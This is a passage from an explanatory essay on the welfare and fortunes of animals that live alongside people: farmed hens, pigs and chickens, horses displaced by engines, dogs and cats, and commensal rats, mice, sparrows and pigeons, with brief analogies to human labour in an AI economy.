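Breeders have selected laying hens for eggs instead of meat. A junglefowl lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year, while a commercial hen lays about 300. Making so many shells draws calcium from the hen's skeleton, and broken breastbones are common in every housing system. Farms usually slaughter hens after a year or so of laying, when output falls. A hen in a conventional cage has less floor space than a sheet of office paper and cannot dust-bathe, perch or lay in a nest. Many farms trim hens' beaks to limit pecking injuries.

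On many farms a sow spends her pregnancy in a stall too narrow to turn around in. Before giving birth, she moves to a farrowing crate, a similar enclosure with space beside it for her piglets. Farmers use the crate because a sow can weigh 200 kg or more and may crush piglets when she lies down. Breeding for large litters has made crushing harder to prevent, since a modern sow often has 14 or more piglets, two or three times as many as a wild boar. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* notes that farms commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic.

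### How researchers measure welfare on farms

Welfare scientists look at the animal's surroundings, such as floor space and air quality, and at the animal itself, for instance by scoring how well it walks. They also test what animals want. A hen that pushes through a heavy door to reach a nest shows that the nest matters to her. These findings are hard to combine into a judgement about a whole life.

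The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, asks panels of scientists to list the harms in each farming system and judge how severe, lasting and common they are. Its 2023 opinion on chickens raised for meat recommended an end to cages, a maximum growth rate of 50 grams a day, and no more than 11 kg of birds per square metre, which is five birds of 2.2 kg. EU law allows up to 42 kg, or about 19 such birds. EFSA also advised against cages for laying hens and crates for sows. The panels were not asked to weigh welfare against cost, so their opinions show what would be better for the animals but not what farmers or shoppers would accept.

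Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso, who founded the Welfare Footprint Project, measure harm to animals by how long they spend in pain at each of four levels. Annoying pain is unpleasant but easy to ignore, and hurtful pain interferes with normal behaviour. Disabling pain dominates the animal's attention, and excruciating pain is unbearable even for a short time. For each condition, such as lameness, researchers estimate how many animals it affects, how long it lasts and how much of that time falls at each level.

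Suppose a disorder affects 20% of a flock, and each affected bird spends 30 waking hours in disabling pain and 70 in hurtful pain. The flock average is then 6 hours of disabling pain and 14 hours of hurtful pain per bird. Adding the averages for all conditions gives a total for each farming system, and the difference between two systems' totals is the effect of a reform that replaces one with the other.

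The project has applied this to the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that includes slower-growing breeds and more space. It estimates that the change spares each bird about 33 hours of disabling pain, with a range of 13 to 53. It also estimates 79 fewer hours of hurtful pain, but the range runs from 260 fewer hours to 99 more. The range is wide partly because slower-growing birds live longer, which gives them more time to experience milder pain. The case for the reform therefore rests mainly on the severe pain it prevents.

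Slower growth has another drawback. If chickens take eight weeks instead of six to reach the same weight, farms must keep a third more of them at any time to produce the same amount of meat, and they also need more feed and land. People could avoid these increases by eating less chicken.

These figures depend on judgements about how pain feels to a bird, and the method does not set how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain. It also measures only pain, not whether a life contains enough pleasure to make up for it. Two people could accept every estimate and still disagree about whether a broiler's life is good or bad overall.

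Beyond birds and mammals, the total depends heavily on which animals can feel. Javanaud and Poore cite scientific evidence of sentience in octopuses and their relatives, and in crabs, shrimp and other decapods. McKay and Shah think there is a real chance that insects are sentient too, but say little is known about what farmed invertebrates experience. If each shrimp counted for 1% as much as a chicken, the 300 billion shrimp killed in a year would count as much as 3 billion chickens. At 25%, they would count about as much as all the chickens killed in a year. No experiment can yet show which weight is closer to the truth.

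### Laws, pledges and reversals

Animal welfare laws leave out many farmed animals. The EU's general directive on farm animal welfare excludes all invertebrates, as Javanaud and Poore point out. In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act largely exempts farming, and the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act covers pigs and cattle but not poultry, which includes more than nine billion chickens a year.

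Reformers have had the most success with cages. The EU banned the barren battery cage for hens in 2012 and restricted sow stalls to the first weeks of pregnancy from 2013. About three-fifths of EU hens now live outside cages, though most of the rest are in larger "enriched" cages. The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a wider ban on cages by the end of 2023, but had not done so by the end of 2025. The British government said in December 2025 that it wanted to move hens out of cages and sows out of farrowing crates.

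American reform has come mainly from states and companies. The cage-free share of the US laying flock rose from under a tenth in the early 2010s to about 40% by early 2025. Many retailers and restaurant chains had pledged to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but that share was far too small for all of them to keep their pledges. California has banned the sale of eggs and pork from farms that don't meet its space rules, and the Supreme Court upheld the pork rules in 2023.

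Bird flu then made eggs scarce and expensive. In February 2025 Nevada passed a law allowing it to suspend its cage-free rules for 120 days, and in July the US Justice Department sued California over its egg standards, arguing that they raised prices. Pledges on chickens raised for meat have proved weaker still. Companies can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and in late 2025 several restaurant chains in Britain, including KFC and Nando's, abandoned their commitment to slower-growing breeds.

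Slower-growing chickens sell in large numbers in China. According to *Effects of Different Rearing Systems (Cage vs. Free-Range) on Growth Performance*, the country produced 14.8 billion broilers in 2024, and 22% of them were yellow-feathered birds, which take longer to raise and which many shoppers prefer for their flavour. That preference spares the birds the fastest growth, but some still live in cages.

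### The case that many farmed lives are good

Farmers often argue that an animal must be healthy to grow well, and that they would lose money by neglecting it. They can point to the share of American broilers that die before slaughter, which fell from 18% in 1925 to about 5% in recent years, according to the National Chicken Council. Much of this drop is because broilers are now slaughtered younger, but the weekly death rate has also fallen by over a third.

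The argument is sound where good treatment and profit go together, as they do in preventing infections, but not where they conflict. A company can make more money from a shed of fast-growing birds even if many of them are lame, and hens can lay well in cages that give them almost nothing to do. High output per animal is weak evidence that the animals live well if people bred them to produce under those conditions.

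Some experts think many farmed animals have lives worth living. Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council, a government advisory body, proposed in 2009 that every farm animal should have at least "a life worth living", and thought some already had a good life. In *Compassion, by the Pound*, a 2011 book with Jayson Lusk, the American agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood scored the lives of farmed animals, with scores below zero meaning a life not worth living. Norwood put beef cattle well above zero, chickens raised for meat slightly above it, and caged hens well below it. Many animal advocates would put chickens raised for meat far below zero.

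The case that farmed animals have good lives is strongest for beef cattle on pasture. They can walk, graze and rest with a herd, and calves usually stay with their mothers for six months or more. Farmers can provide water in a drought and treat disease. But many farms castrate and dehorn calves without pain relief, and in the United States most beef cattle spend their last months in crowded feedlots. Dairy calves have a worse start, since farmers usually separate them from their mothers soon after birth. Still, cattle in a well-run grazing herd get much of what they seem to want, and many of them plausibly have good lives.

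But cattle are only about 5% of the living animals in the table above. Adding sheep and goats, many of which also graze, brings the share to about one in eight. Even if all these animals lived well, the average for farmed land animals would still depend mainly on chickens.

### The wild ancestors

Farming made some species numerous but did little for their wild relatives. The aurochs, the ancestor of cattle, once ranged across Europe, much of Asia and North Africa. People hunted it and turned its habitat into fields and pasture for their own cattle. Polish kings protected the last herd in the Jaktorów forest and paid local people to look after it, but the last known aurochs died there in 1627. Some of its genes survive in more than a billion cattle, but no population lives as the aurochs did.

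Other wild ancestors of farm animals have fared better. Wild boar remain common across much of Europe and Asia, helped by large litters and a varied diet. The ancestors of sheep and goats, the Asiatic mouflon and the bezoar ibex, survive in the mountains of western Asia, though hunting and competition with livestock have reduced their numbers.

The red junglefowl is still widespread in the forests of South and South-East Asia and is in no immediate danger of extinction. Its main long-term threat is village chickens. Wild and domestic birds still interbreed freely, as Siegel notes, so junglefowl can survive in a forest while gradually becoming less wild.

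## What happened to the animals people keep for work or company?

Working animals are secure only while nothing else does their job more cheaply, and pets depend on people staying fond of them. People have kept horses for both work and company, so their history shows what can happen to a species when its labour loses its value.

### How engines raised the demand for horses

Horse numbers grew quickly in the early industrial age. Britain had just over a million horses in 1811 and more than three million in 1901, according to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*. The American counts below come from the US Department of Agriculture's *Changes in the U.S. Equine Industry, 1998−2015* (2017). They cover only animals on farms, and those for 1900 to 1950 leave out donkeys.

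| Year | Horses, mules and donkeys on US farms (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 4.9 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1978 | 2.0 |
| 2007 | 4.3 |
| 2012 | 3.9 |

Railways took over long-distance haulage, but nearly everything that travelled by rail needed a horse and cart at both ends of the journey, as Morris points out in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007). In ten large American cities, the number of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, rose by 328% between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose by 105%. The number of horses owned by British railway companies peaked at 27,826 in 1913, according to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016). Steam engines could not easily move about, so an economy that ran on steam needed millions of horses for the work engines could not reach, the historian Ann Greene argues in *Horses at Work*, reviewed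 in The Wilson Quarterly's *Animal Power* (2009).

Machines that made each horse more productive had a similar effect. An omnibus, a large coach that ran on a fixed city route, typically needed eleven horses a day. Putting the vehicles on rails let a horse pull twice the load and raised speeds by half. Each trip then took less horse labour, but fares fell and so many more people rode that the companies needed more horses than before. On farms, horses pulled the new mowers and harvesting machines. *Horses on Farms Today* (Evans, 1951) reports that the number of farm horses in England and Wales rose by about 110,000 between 1881 and 1910, even though farmers were ploughing less land.

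Horses lived hard lives despite the high demand for them. Feed and city stabling cost so much that owners often found it cheaper to work a few horses to death than to keep more and work each one less. Morris puts the life expectancy of a streetcar horse at barely two years, presumably counted from the start of its working life. Drivers whipped their horses, and iron horseshoes slipped on paved streets. In 1880 New York cleared nearly 15,000 dead horses from its streets.

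### How engines replaced horses

Machines replaced horses one job at a time. Electric streetcars took over city passengers, and by the 1920s lorries had taken over most freight. The number of American horses living off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925, according to figures cited in *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could do both, went on sale in 1924. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

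Olmstead and Rhode explain the timing by treating the horse as equipment that farmers must eventually replace. Suppose that raising a foal to working age costs $100. Breeding is profitable while a grown horse sells for $150. If competition from tractors cuts the price to $70, breeding loses money, but a farmer who already owns a horse will keep it as long as its work each year is worth more than its feed and care.

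The American record fits this account. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. By 1931 breeders were producing only about half the foals needed to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules on farms rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Millions of ageing horses went on working beside tractors because horses had become so cheap. Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed for a while, since farmers who needed less hay and oats grew other crops on the land, and crop prices fell.

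Falling prices could protect horses only up to a point, because even a horse that cost almost nothing had to be fed. Each mature farm horse needed the crops from about three acres, whether it worked or not. By 1956, two-thirds of the American farms that still used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days a year, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). Once a tractor could do the work for less than it cost to keep a horse, even a free horse was too expensive. For this reason, writers on AI often cite the horse when they ask whether human labour could lose its value too.

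Britain's horse population also fell, from about 1.88 million in 1924 to 1.25 million in 1934, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935). Evans found that the number of horses on farms in England and Wales halved between 1939 and 1950, while the number of heavy-breed foals fell by 89%. Relative to the area under crops, each additional tractor was associated with the loss of about three working horses.

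### What happened to the surplus horses

Farmers let many of their horses grow old and didn't replace them, but other horses went to slaughter as they became less valuable for work. According to Csorba, inspected American slaughterhouses killed about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food in 1940 and more than 357,000 in 1952. The total for 1940 to 1958 was about 3.4 million. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

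In Britain, people ate many of the surplus horses while other meat was scarce. The number slaughtered each year rose from 17,000 in 1938 to 86,000 in 1948, according to The Spectator (1953). The Blue Cross, an animal charity, reported in 1952 that 719,500 farm horses had gone to slaughter since 1939 (cited in Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*).

Some horses got a little protection because the public was fond of them. After the First World War, the British Army sold about 500,000 horses for work and 61,000 unfit ones for meat. People worried about how the horses would live, so the War Office had every buyer investigated and promised to destroy unwanted animals rather than sell them to cruel owners.

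Donkeys still work in much of Africa and Asia, where many families cannot afford a vehicle. Chinese companies make a traditional medicine called ejiao from donkey skins, and rising demand for it has made many donkeys worth more dead than alive. African Union leaders agreed in 2024 to suspend the slaughter of donkeys for their skins.

### Horses as leisure animals

American horse numbers reached a low in the 1970s and then partly recovered as more people kept horses for riding and sport. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* put the total at 6.65 million in 2023. That is more than three times the 1978 farm count, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the farm census misses many horses that live elsewhere, as Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* explains. With off-farm horses included in both years, the 2023 total is about a quarter of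 the 1920 total.

The recovery mostly excluded animals bred for heavy work. American farms had 5.7 million mules in 1925, but fewer than 300,000 mules and donkeys in 2012. By contrast, registrations of Thoroughbred foals, bred mainly for racing, rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024).

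Demand for leisure horses also rises and falls. Registrations of the main American breeds were 55% lower in 2022 than in 2001, and most of the fall came around the 2008 recession. Britain had about 847,000 horses in 2019, down from 944,000 in 2015, according to Horse & Hound. In a 2024 survey cited by the accountancy body ICAEW, 39% of British owners said costs were affecting their ability to keep their horses.

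Most leisure horses have much easier lives than streetcar horses had. Many owners look after a horse for years after they stop riding it. The USDA found that the share of horses aged 20 or over rose from 5.6% in 1998 to 11.4% in 2015, partly because breeders produced fewer foals and partly because fewer of the oldest horses died each year. But horses are herd animals that graze for most of the day when they can, and many stables keep each one alone in a box. Some develop repetitive habits such as crib-biting, gripping a rail with their teeth and sucking in air. Racehorses also risk fatal injuries, and those too slow to race need new owners while still young.

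### Dogs and wolves

Dogs outnumber wolves by several thousand to one. Gompper's *One billion dogs?* extrapolates from hundreds of local estimates to a total of 987 million dogs, while WellBeing International's *Global Dog Populations* gives about 800 million. Grey wolves number 200,000 to 250,000, according to the World Land Trust's *Grey Wolf*, and have lost about a third of their historical range, though they have returned to some places where people had wiped them out.

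Many of the world's dogs roam freely instead of living as pets in the Western sense. WellBeing International classes about 300 million, or just under 40%, as street dogs, whose movements nobody controls. *Stepping up dog population management to achieve rabies elimination*, from WOAH, the intergovernmental body for animal health, says that 75% of more than 700 million dogs roam freely. Part of the gap comes from dogs that have a home but spend some of the day outside unsupervised. In rich countries, at least nine in ten dogs live under an owner's control, while in poor countries nearly all rural dogs roam.

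Free-roaming dogs keep some of a wolf's autonomy, since they choose their own mates and companions, but they live mainly on human food and waste. Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 street-born pups in West Bengal and found that only 19% survived to breeding age. People had a part in 63% of the deaths, including those from traffic, poisoning and beatings. Many wolf pups also die in their first year, and adult wolves face hunger, injuries from prey and attacks by rival packs. So a street dog may live no better than a wolf, and the huge number of dogs is weak evidence that dogs in general are better off.

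The case that pet dogs have gained is stronger. In Britain, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues analysed records of more than 580,000 dogs and found a median lifespan of 12.5 years, which very few wild wolves reach. Owners provide regular meals and shelter, and veterinary care is spreading. Malaysia's first small-animal clinic opened in 1980, and the country now has about 500, according to WellBeing International.

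### The cat's route into human company

Cats seem to have begun living with people largely on their own initiative. Early farmers in the Near East stored grain, which attracted mice, and the mice attracted wildcats. People had good reason to tolerate the cats, which hunted the mice and left the grain alone. In Cyprus, a person and a cat were buried side by side about 9,500 years ago, long before anyone bred cats for their looks.

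Cats changed less than dogs. They still hunt, and Gompper notes that they can survive without people, whereas nearly all dogs depend on human food. Until recently, most pet cats came and went freely and chose their own mates. This independence has harmed some wild relatives, and interbreeding with domestic cats has almost eliminated the wildcat in Scotland.

### How well do pets live?

Many pets appear to value their owners for more than food. In 1998 József Topál and colleagues adapted a test that psychologists use with infants, and observed 51 dogs in an unfamiliar room with their owner, with a stranger and alone. The dogs played and explored more when their owner was there, and many waited at the door when the owner left. This is good evidence that dogs become attached to their owners, but attachment also makes separation distressing. In a Finnish survey of 13,700 dogs, owners reported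 fear of noises in 32% and separation problems in about 5%. Many dogs spend the working day alone indoors, and owners may not notice distress in a dog that waits quietly.

Affection can also lead people to breed unhealthy animals. Pugs, French bulldogs and other flat-faced dogs have short skulls, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match, so it blocks the airway. Many of these dogs struggle to breathe during exercise, overheat easily and sleep badly. McMillan and colleagues found that flat-faced breeds had a median lifespan of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 years for dogs with medium-length muzzles.

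People continue to buy these breeds because they like the large eyes and round faces, and in 2022 the French bulldog became the most popular breed on the American Kennel Club's register. Many owners do not recognise the harm. When Rowena Packer and colleagues questioned the owners of dogs with the airway disorder in 2012, more than half said their dog had no breathing problem. Breeders could reduce the disease by selecting for longer muzzles or crossing with other breeds, but buyers would have to accept dogs with different faces.

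Human affection also doesn't reliably protect pets. According to 2019 estimates that EBSCO reproduces, about 3.1 million dogs and 3.2 million cats entered American shelters each year, and shelters killed about 920,000 animals. The number killed each year was probably more than ten million in the 1970s and had fallen to roughly 600,000 by 2024. WellBeing International estimates that the share of American pet dogs entering shelters each year fell from about 30% in the early 1970s to 5% today. Much of the improvement comes from neutering, which reduces the number of unwanted litters.

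### Control over breeding, movement and death

People decide most of the main events in even a well-loved pet's life. A breeder usually chooses its parents and sells it at about eight weeks old, whereas young wolves often stay with their parents for a year or more. Most American owners then have their dog or cat neutered, which prevents litters that might end up in shelters, but the animal never mates or raises young. But perhaps half of the world's dogs, including some with owners, breed freely, according to Faunalytics' *What Dogs Can Teach Us About Global Challenges*.

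Owners also decide where a pet may go. Leads, fences and closed doors keep it away from traffic and stop it from harming wildlife, but they limit its exercise and contact with other animals. Indoor cats avoid cars and fights, but they depend on people for the variety they would find outside.

An owner's power to end a pet's life can benefit the pet. A vet can spare a dog with cancer weeks of pain, which nobody does for a dying wolf. But in Britain a vet may also lawfully kill a healthy dog at its owner's request. German law requires a reasonable ground for killing any vertebrate, which limits the owner's power but doesn't give the animal any.

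The animal rights lawyers Gary Francione and Anna Charlton think this dependence is wrong in itself. They live with rescued dogs, but argued in a 2016 essay that people should care for existing pets and stop breeding new ones. They would let dogs die out even if every future dog could have a loving home. Donaldson and Kymlicka, who argue in *Zoopolis* that domesticated animals should be citizens, reply that preventing all of them from breeding would be another serious use of human power over them.

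Francione and Charlton's position is hard to defend on welfare grounds if most future dogs would have good lives. Their argument is stronger as a warning about risk, because even a dog with a devoted owner can end up in a shelter if the owner dies, loses a job or moves to a flat that bars pets.

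## Why do rats, pigeons and other uninvited animals thrive around people?

Commensal animals depend on people but have no owner who decides whether they are kept or when they die. A city rat lives on surplus food and shelter, which people produce but do not use or guard, and rat numbers depend largely on how much surplus there is.

### What commensals gain from people

Cities have surplus food all year. Rats eat what people discard and nest close to it, in sewers, in the bare soil around street trees or under old furniture. Cold limits how much small mammals can forage and breed, and buildings and drains shelter rats from it. Predators are a smaller threat than in the countryside. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) notes that predators tend to avoid the densest parts of cities, and cites research in one urban setting that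 found feral cats' predation rate on rats was below 1%.

Most wild animals cannot use this surplus. The exceptions usually eat many kinds of food, tolerate noise and disturbance, and breed fast. A brown rat can have 50 to 80 surviving young in a year, according to Mousa's *How Alberta eradicated rats*. A gorilla usually has one baby every four to six years, so gorillas could never replace losses like those rats suffer from traffic, traps and poison.

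### How mice and sparrows moved in

House mice began living with people before anyone farmed. *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) examines fossil mouse teeth from the Levant that span 200,000 years. The researchers distinguished house mice from a wild relative, the short-tailed mouse, by measuring slight differences in the outlines of their molars in high-resolution images.

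About 15,000 years ago the Natufians, hunter-gatherers in the eastern Mediterranean, began to stay in one place for long periods. At their settlement of Ain Mallaha in the Jordan Valley, house mice pushed out most of the wild short-tailed mice. When drought or food shortages forced people to move more often, the short-tailed mice became more common again. House mice began living alongside people more than 3,000 years before the earliest known farming villages, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement*.

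People moved more in dry periods, so the fossils alone cannot rule out that the climate favoured one mouse over the other. A comparison of living mice holds the climate constant. The researchers set traps in and around Maasai herders' settlements in southern Kenya, where two species of spiny mouse are about equally common. One species made up 87% of the catch inside the houses, according to National Geographic's *Humans 'Domesticated' Mice 15,000 Years Ago* (2017). House mice made up a similar share, 80%, at Ain Mallaha. Weissbrod suggests that house mice were more agile and less fussy about food, as Archaeology's *Mice May Have Lived With Humans Long Before Farming* reports, but teeth cannot confirm that they were more agile.

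The mice then spread with human stores and trade. *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal* (2020), based on 829 specimens from 43 archaeological contexts, dates their arrival in Cyprus to about 10,800 years ago, presumably as stowaways on boats. They reached eastern Europe only 6,500 years ago and southern Europe only 4,000 years ago, when larger settlements and exchange networks developed. Farmers had lived in parts of Europe for some two thousand years before the mice arrived, so small farming villages seem not to have been enough.

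House sparrows joined people later and changed genetically in the process. Geneticists compared the genomes of 120 sparrows, including Bactrianus sparrows, a closely related Near Eastern lineage that does not live alongside people. The two lineages split about 11,000 years ago, and house sparrow numbers expanded about 6,000 years ago, which fits the spread of farming. The strongest sign of recent selection in house sparrows is in a region containing a gene that affects skull development and another from a family that helps animals digest starch. Genes in that family also changed in dogs and people as they came to eat more starch. Some variant in this region spread quickly, but the comparison doesn't show which gene mattered or why. If it was the starch gene, sparrows adapted to farmed grain without anyone breeding them for it.

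### The pigeon's change of role

Feral pigeons descend from rock doves, which people domesticated thousands of years ago for meat and later used for fertiliser, from their droppings, and for carrying messages, because they fly home. Breeders still keep pigeons for meat and for show, and *Whole‐genome sequencing reveals the artificial selection and local environmental adaptability of pigeons* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared seven such breeds. But chicken, factory-made fertiliser and the telegraph replaced pigeons for most of these uses.

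Unlike horses that were no longer needed for work, pigeons could feed themselves. Wild rock doves nest on cliffs and eat seeds, so escaped domestic pigeons and their descendants could nest on building ledges and eat spilled grain and scraps. Domestication may have helped, since people had bred pigeons to tolerate company and to raise young for much of the year. Once pigeons were no longer useful, people stopped protecting them, and many cities now treat them as pests.

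### Are city rats increasing?

Few cities count their rats, so Richardson and colleagues used public complaints and inspection reports from 16 cities, covering 7 to 17 years in each. They left out cities that had changed their recording methods or grouped rats with other pests. For each city, they ran a Mann-Kendall test, which compares every month with every later month and counts how often the later one has more reports.

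Rat reports rose significantly in eleven cities, with the strongest trends in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St Louis. The test measures how consistently reports rose, not how much, so although Washington's score was three times Boston's, its rat population did not necessarily grow three times as fast.

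Rats increased more in cities that had warmed more, had less vegetation or were more crowded. Five factors together explained 66% of the variation between cities. Warming accounted for about 41% of the explained variation, lack of vegetation for 34% and human density for 19%, while a city's wealth and winter minimum temperature contributed little. Warmer weather could let rats forage and breed for more of the year, but Richardson and colleagues did not find that reports of rats rose most in the cold months, as they should have if this were the main reason. The study covered only 16 cities, and warming and crowding were correlated, so it cannot establish how much of the rise is due to climate.

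Complaints also depend on how willing residents are to contact their city government, and a better-known hotline can bring in more reports even if the number of rats hasn't grown. But in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities, researchers found that complaints closely matched the numbers of rats they trapped, so the records are reasonable evidence of rising numbers in most of these 16 cities. They are weak evidence about the rest of the world, since 13 of the cities are in the United States and none is in the tropics.

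### Why killing rats rarely works for long

Suppose a city block has enough food and shelter for 100 rats, and poison kills 90 of them. The ten survivors each have far more food. If their numbers double every two months, the block has 80 rats again after six months, even if none arrive from neighbouring streets. Sealing half the food in bins would lower the number of rats the block can support for as long as the bins stayed shut.

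New York greatly increased its use of rat poison between 2014 and 2019, but rat sightings kept rising. On its own, this is weak evidence that poison fails, because a city with more rats has reason to use more poison. But an intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, reduced rat numbers very little, as Richardson and colleagues note. Some rats have inherited resistance to common poisons, and animals that eat poisoned rats can die too.

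Many cities still rely on poison because it lets them respond quickly to complaints. Chicago's inspector general examined the city's rat control from July 2023 to July 2024 and found that workers mostly poisoned rats case by case instead of monitoring sanitary conditions and acting on them. The audit concluded that the programme was "unlikely to achieve longterm control" (Myers, 2026, *Chicago’s Infamous Rat Problem Won’t Go Away Under Current Plan, Audit Finds*).

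To exterminate a population, people have to put every animal at risk, kill faster than the survivors breed, and stop others from moving in. Small islands make all three possible. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 820 attempts to remove rats from islands, most of them to protect native wildlife. It reports a success rate of 88%, but that excludes 135 cases in which rats later returned. If those count as failures, about 72% of the attempts with a known outcome succeeded.

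Poison was the main method in 95% of the successes. Teams spread it over the whole island, often from the air, so that every rat can reach some, and the sea keeps new rats from arriving. Of the 545 successes, 496 were on uninhabited islands, and half were on islands of about 10 hectares or less. Where people live, rats have other food, boats can bring more rats, and poison endangers pets and livestock. *The LAST Mile* (2026) also lists regulation and public opposition as limits.

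### How Alberta kept rats out

Alberta, a Canadian province of almost five million people, has kept rats from settling for more than seventy years. Brown rats spread west across neighbouring Saskatchewan from the 1920s at about 24 km a year, and in 1950 a health department crew found them on an Alberta farm. The Government of Alberta's *Rat control methods* explains that rats could enter only from the east, because the Rocky Mountains, northern forest and thinly settled southern prairie blocked the other routes.

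The rats' dependence on people also made them easier to find. In Canada, brown rats cannot survive in natural areas or live through the winter in cultivated fields, so inspectors could focus on buildings and grain stores. The province set up a control zone 600 km long and 29 km wide along its eastern border, where inspectors checked every property. The law required every person and municipality to destroy rats.

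Rat control in Alberta was slow and harsh. According to the Government of Alberta's *History of rat control in Alberta*, contractors blew more than 60 tonnes of arsenic powder under 8,000 farm buildings in 1952 and 1953, and some of it poisoned livestock and pets. Known infestations in the border area rose from one in 1950 to 573 in 1955 and did not fall sharply until after 1959. Inspectors now confirm one to five infestations a year.

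Alberta is "rat-free" in the sense that it has no resident breeding population of rats. Rats still arrive, increasingly as stowaways in vehicles (O'Donovan, 2026, *How Alberta went "rat free"*). The province succeeded because it acted while rats lived only in a narrow strip of farmland along its border. New York has no such border to defend, and its rats have been established for more than two centuries.

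### What happens when the surplus shrinks

New York has recently had more success by taking away food. Since November 2024, buildings with one to nine homes have had to put their rubbish in sealed bins instead of leaving bags on the pavement. Reported rat sightings over the next twelve months were more than 20% lower than in the year before, according to the New York City Department of Sanitation's *NYC Rats Are Fleeing* (2025). In the first seven months of 2026, they were another 22% below the same period of 2025, according to Human Progress' *New York City Reports Fewer Rat Sightings* (2026). The city plans to have all rubbish bags off its streets by the end of 2031, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Takes Major Step Toward Citywide Trash Containerization* (2026).

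These figures only count complaints, and people may be seeing fewer rats partly because the animals no longer gather around bags on the pavement. Even so, such a long fall after years of increase suggests that the bins are working. Basel, in Switzerland, had similar results with pigeons. Years of shooting and trapping made no lasting difference, but the flocks shrank by about half within roughly four years once the city persuaded residents to stop feeding them and removed eggs from supervised lofts.

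People can also remove a surplus by accident, as they did with the house sparrow. Sparrows in towns ate oats spilled from horses' nosebags and undigested grain in the droppings. Summers-Smith's *Changes in the House Sparrow Population in Britain* reports that urban sparrows declined sharply when motor vehicles replaced horses in the 1920s. Records from the time are thin, but Bergtold described the same decline in Denver in 1921, in *The English Sparrow (Passer domesticus) and the Motor Vehicle*. Sparrows had almost disappeared from the city's business district. People switched to motor vehicles for reasons unrelated to sparrows, and people living off the surplus of an AI economy could be just as exposed to changes that had nothing to do with them.

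Britain's sparrows later recovered as towns and farming expanded, and reached 12 to 15 million breeding pairs in 1970, but only about 6 million pairs remained by the early 2000s. On farmland, numbers fell by about 60% between 1979 and the mid-1990s, as changes in farming left less seed on the ground in winter. *Assessing factors associated with changes in the numbers of birds visiting gardens* describes an experiment in which sparrow population trends improved when researchers spread extra seed on farmland in winter. This is strong evidence that food was limiting sparrow numbers there.

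The decline in cities is harder to explain. Sparrow numbers in suburban London have fallen by 71% since 1995, according to Dadam, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Avian malaria-mediated population decline of a widespread iconic bird species*. In two London feeding experiments they cite, extra mealworms helped more chicks leave the nest but did not increase the number that later bred, and extra seed all year did not improve winter survival. Food shortage therefore does not seem to be the main cause in London.

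Dadam and colleagues tested 380 London sparrows and found malaria parasites in 74% of them. Birds with heavier infections survived less well, and colonies with heavier infections grew more slowly or shrank. But the study covered only 11 colonies, and birds may carry more parasites because they are already in poor health. Other possible causes of the sparrow's decline include air pollution, cats and a shortage of nest holes in modern or renovated buildings. *Drivers of the changing abundance of European birds at two spatial scales* (2023) still calls the decline in Europe "something of a mystery".

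Feral pigeons live in the same city centres and did not decline with the sparrows. Summers-Smith points out that pigeons feed their chicks on crop milk, a secretion they can produce from a plant diet, whereas sparrow chicks need insects. Pigeons also still have ledges to nest on. Sparrows breed in colonies, and Summers-Smith suggests that they stop breeding when a colony becomes too small, so a slow loss of food or nest sites could end in a sudden collapse. However, he found reports of stable sparrow numbers in Manchester and Berlin.

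### How good is life as a commensal?

Rats have become very numerous by living around people. The brown rat and the black rat live on every continent except Antarctica. Mousa quotes an estimate of about three million rats in New York, roughly one for every three residents, though it comes from a pest control company. Such success can be temporary, as it was for the sparrow.

The welfare of wild rats is much less certain, because scientists have studied laboratory rats far more closely than rats in sewers. Most wild brown rats die within a year. Many would die young without human interference, but people kill some in especially bad ways. The most common rat poisons prevent blood from clotting, so the rat bleeds internally, often for several days, and a glue trap can hold a rat until it dies of thirst or exhaustion. A rat that escapes these dangers has food, company and plenty to explore, and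 its adult life is probably better than a caged hen's. Whether the average rat's life is worth living depends mainly on how much weight we give the early deaths.

Commensals have more autonomy than almost any other animals that live close to people. They choose their own mates and nest sites, and people don't select which of them breed. But they cannot easily leave, because many depend on people to survive. A brown rat in Canada needs a heated building or a grain store to get through the winter, and some populations of house sparrows have died out after people moved away.

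Commensals also have little protection from the people they depend on. The Animal Welfare Act in England and Wales covers a rat only once someone has caught it alive, and Alberta's law requires people to kill rats. No city grants its rats the secure right to stay that Donaldson and Kymlicka propose. Rats remain free only because people have not found an affordable way to get rid of them.

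## How far have wild vertebrates declined?

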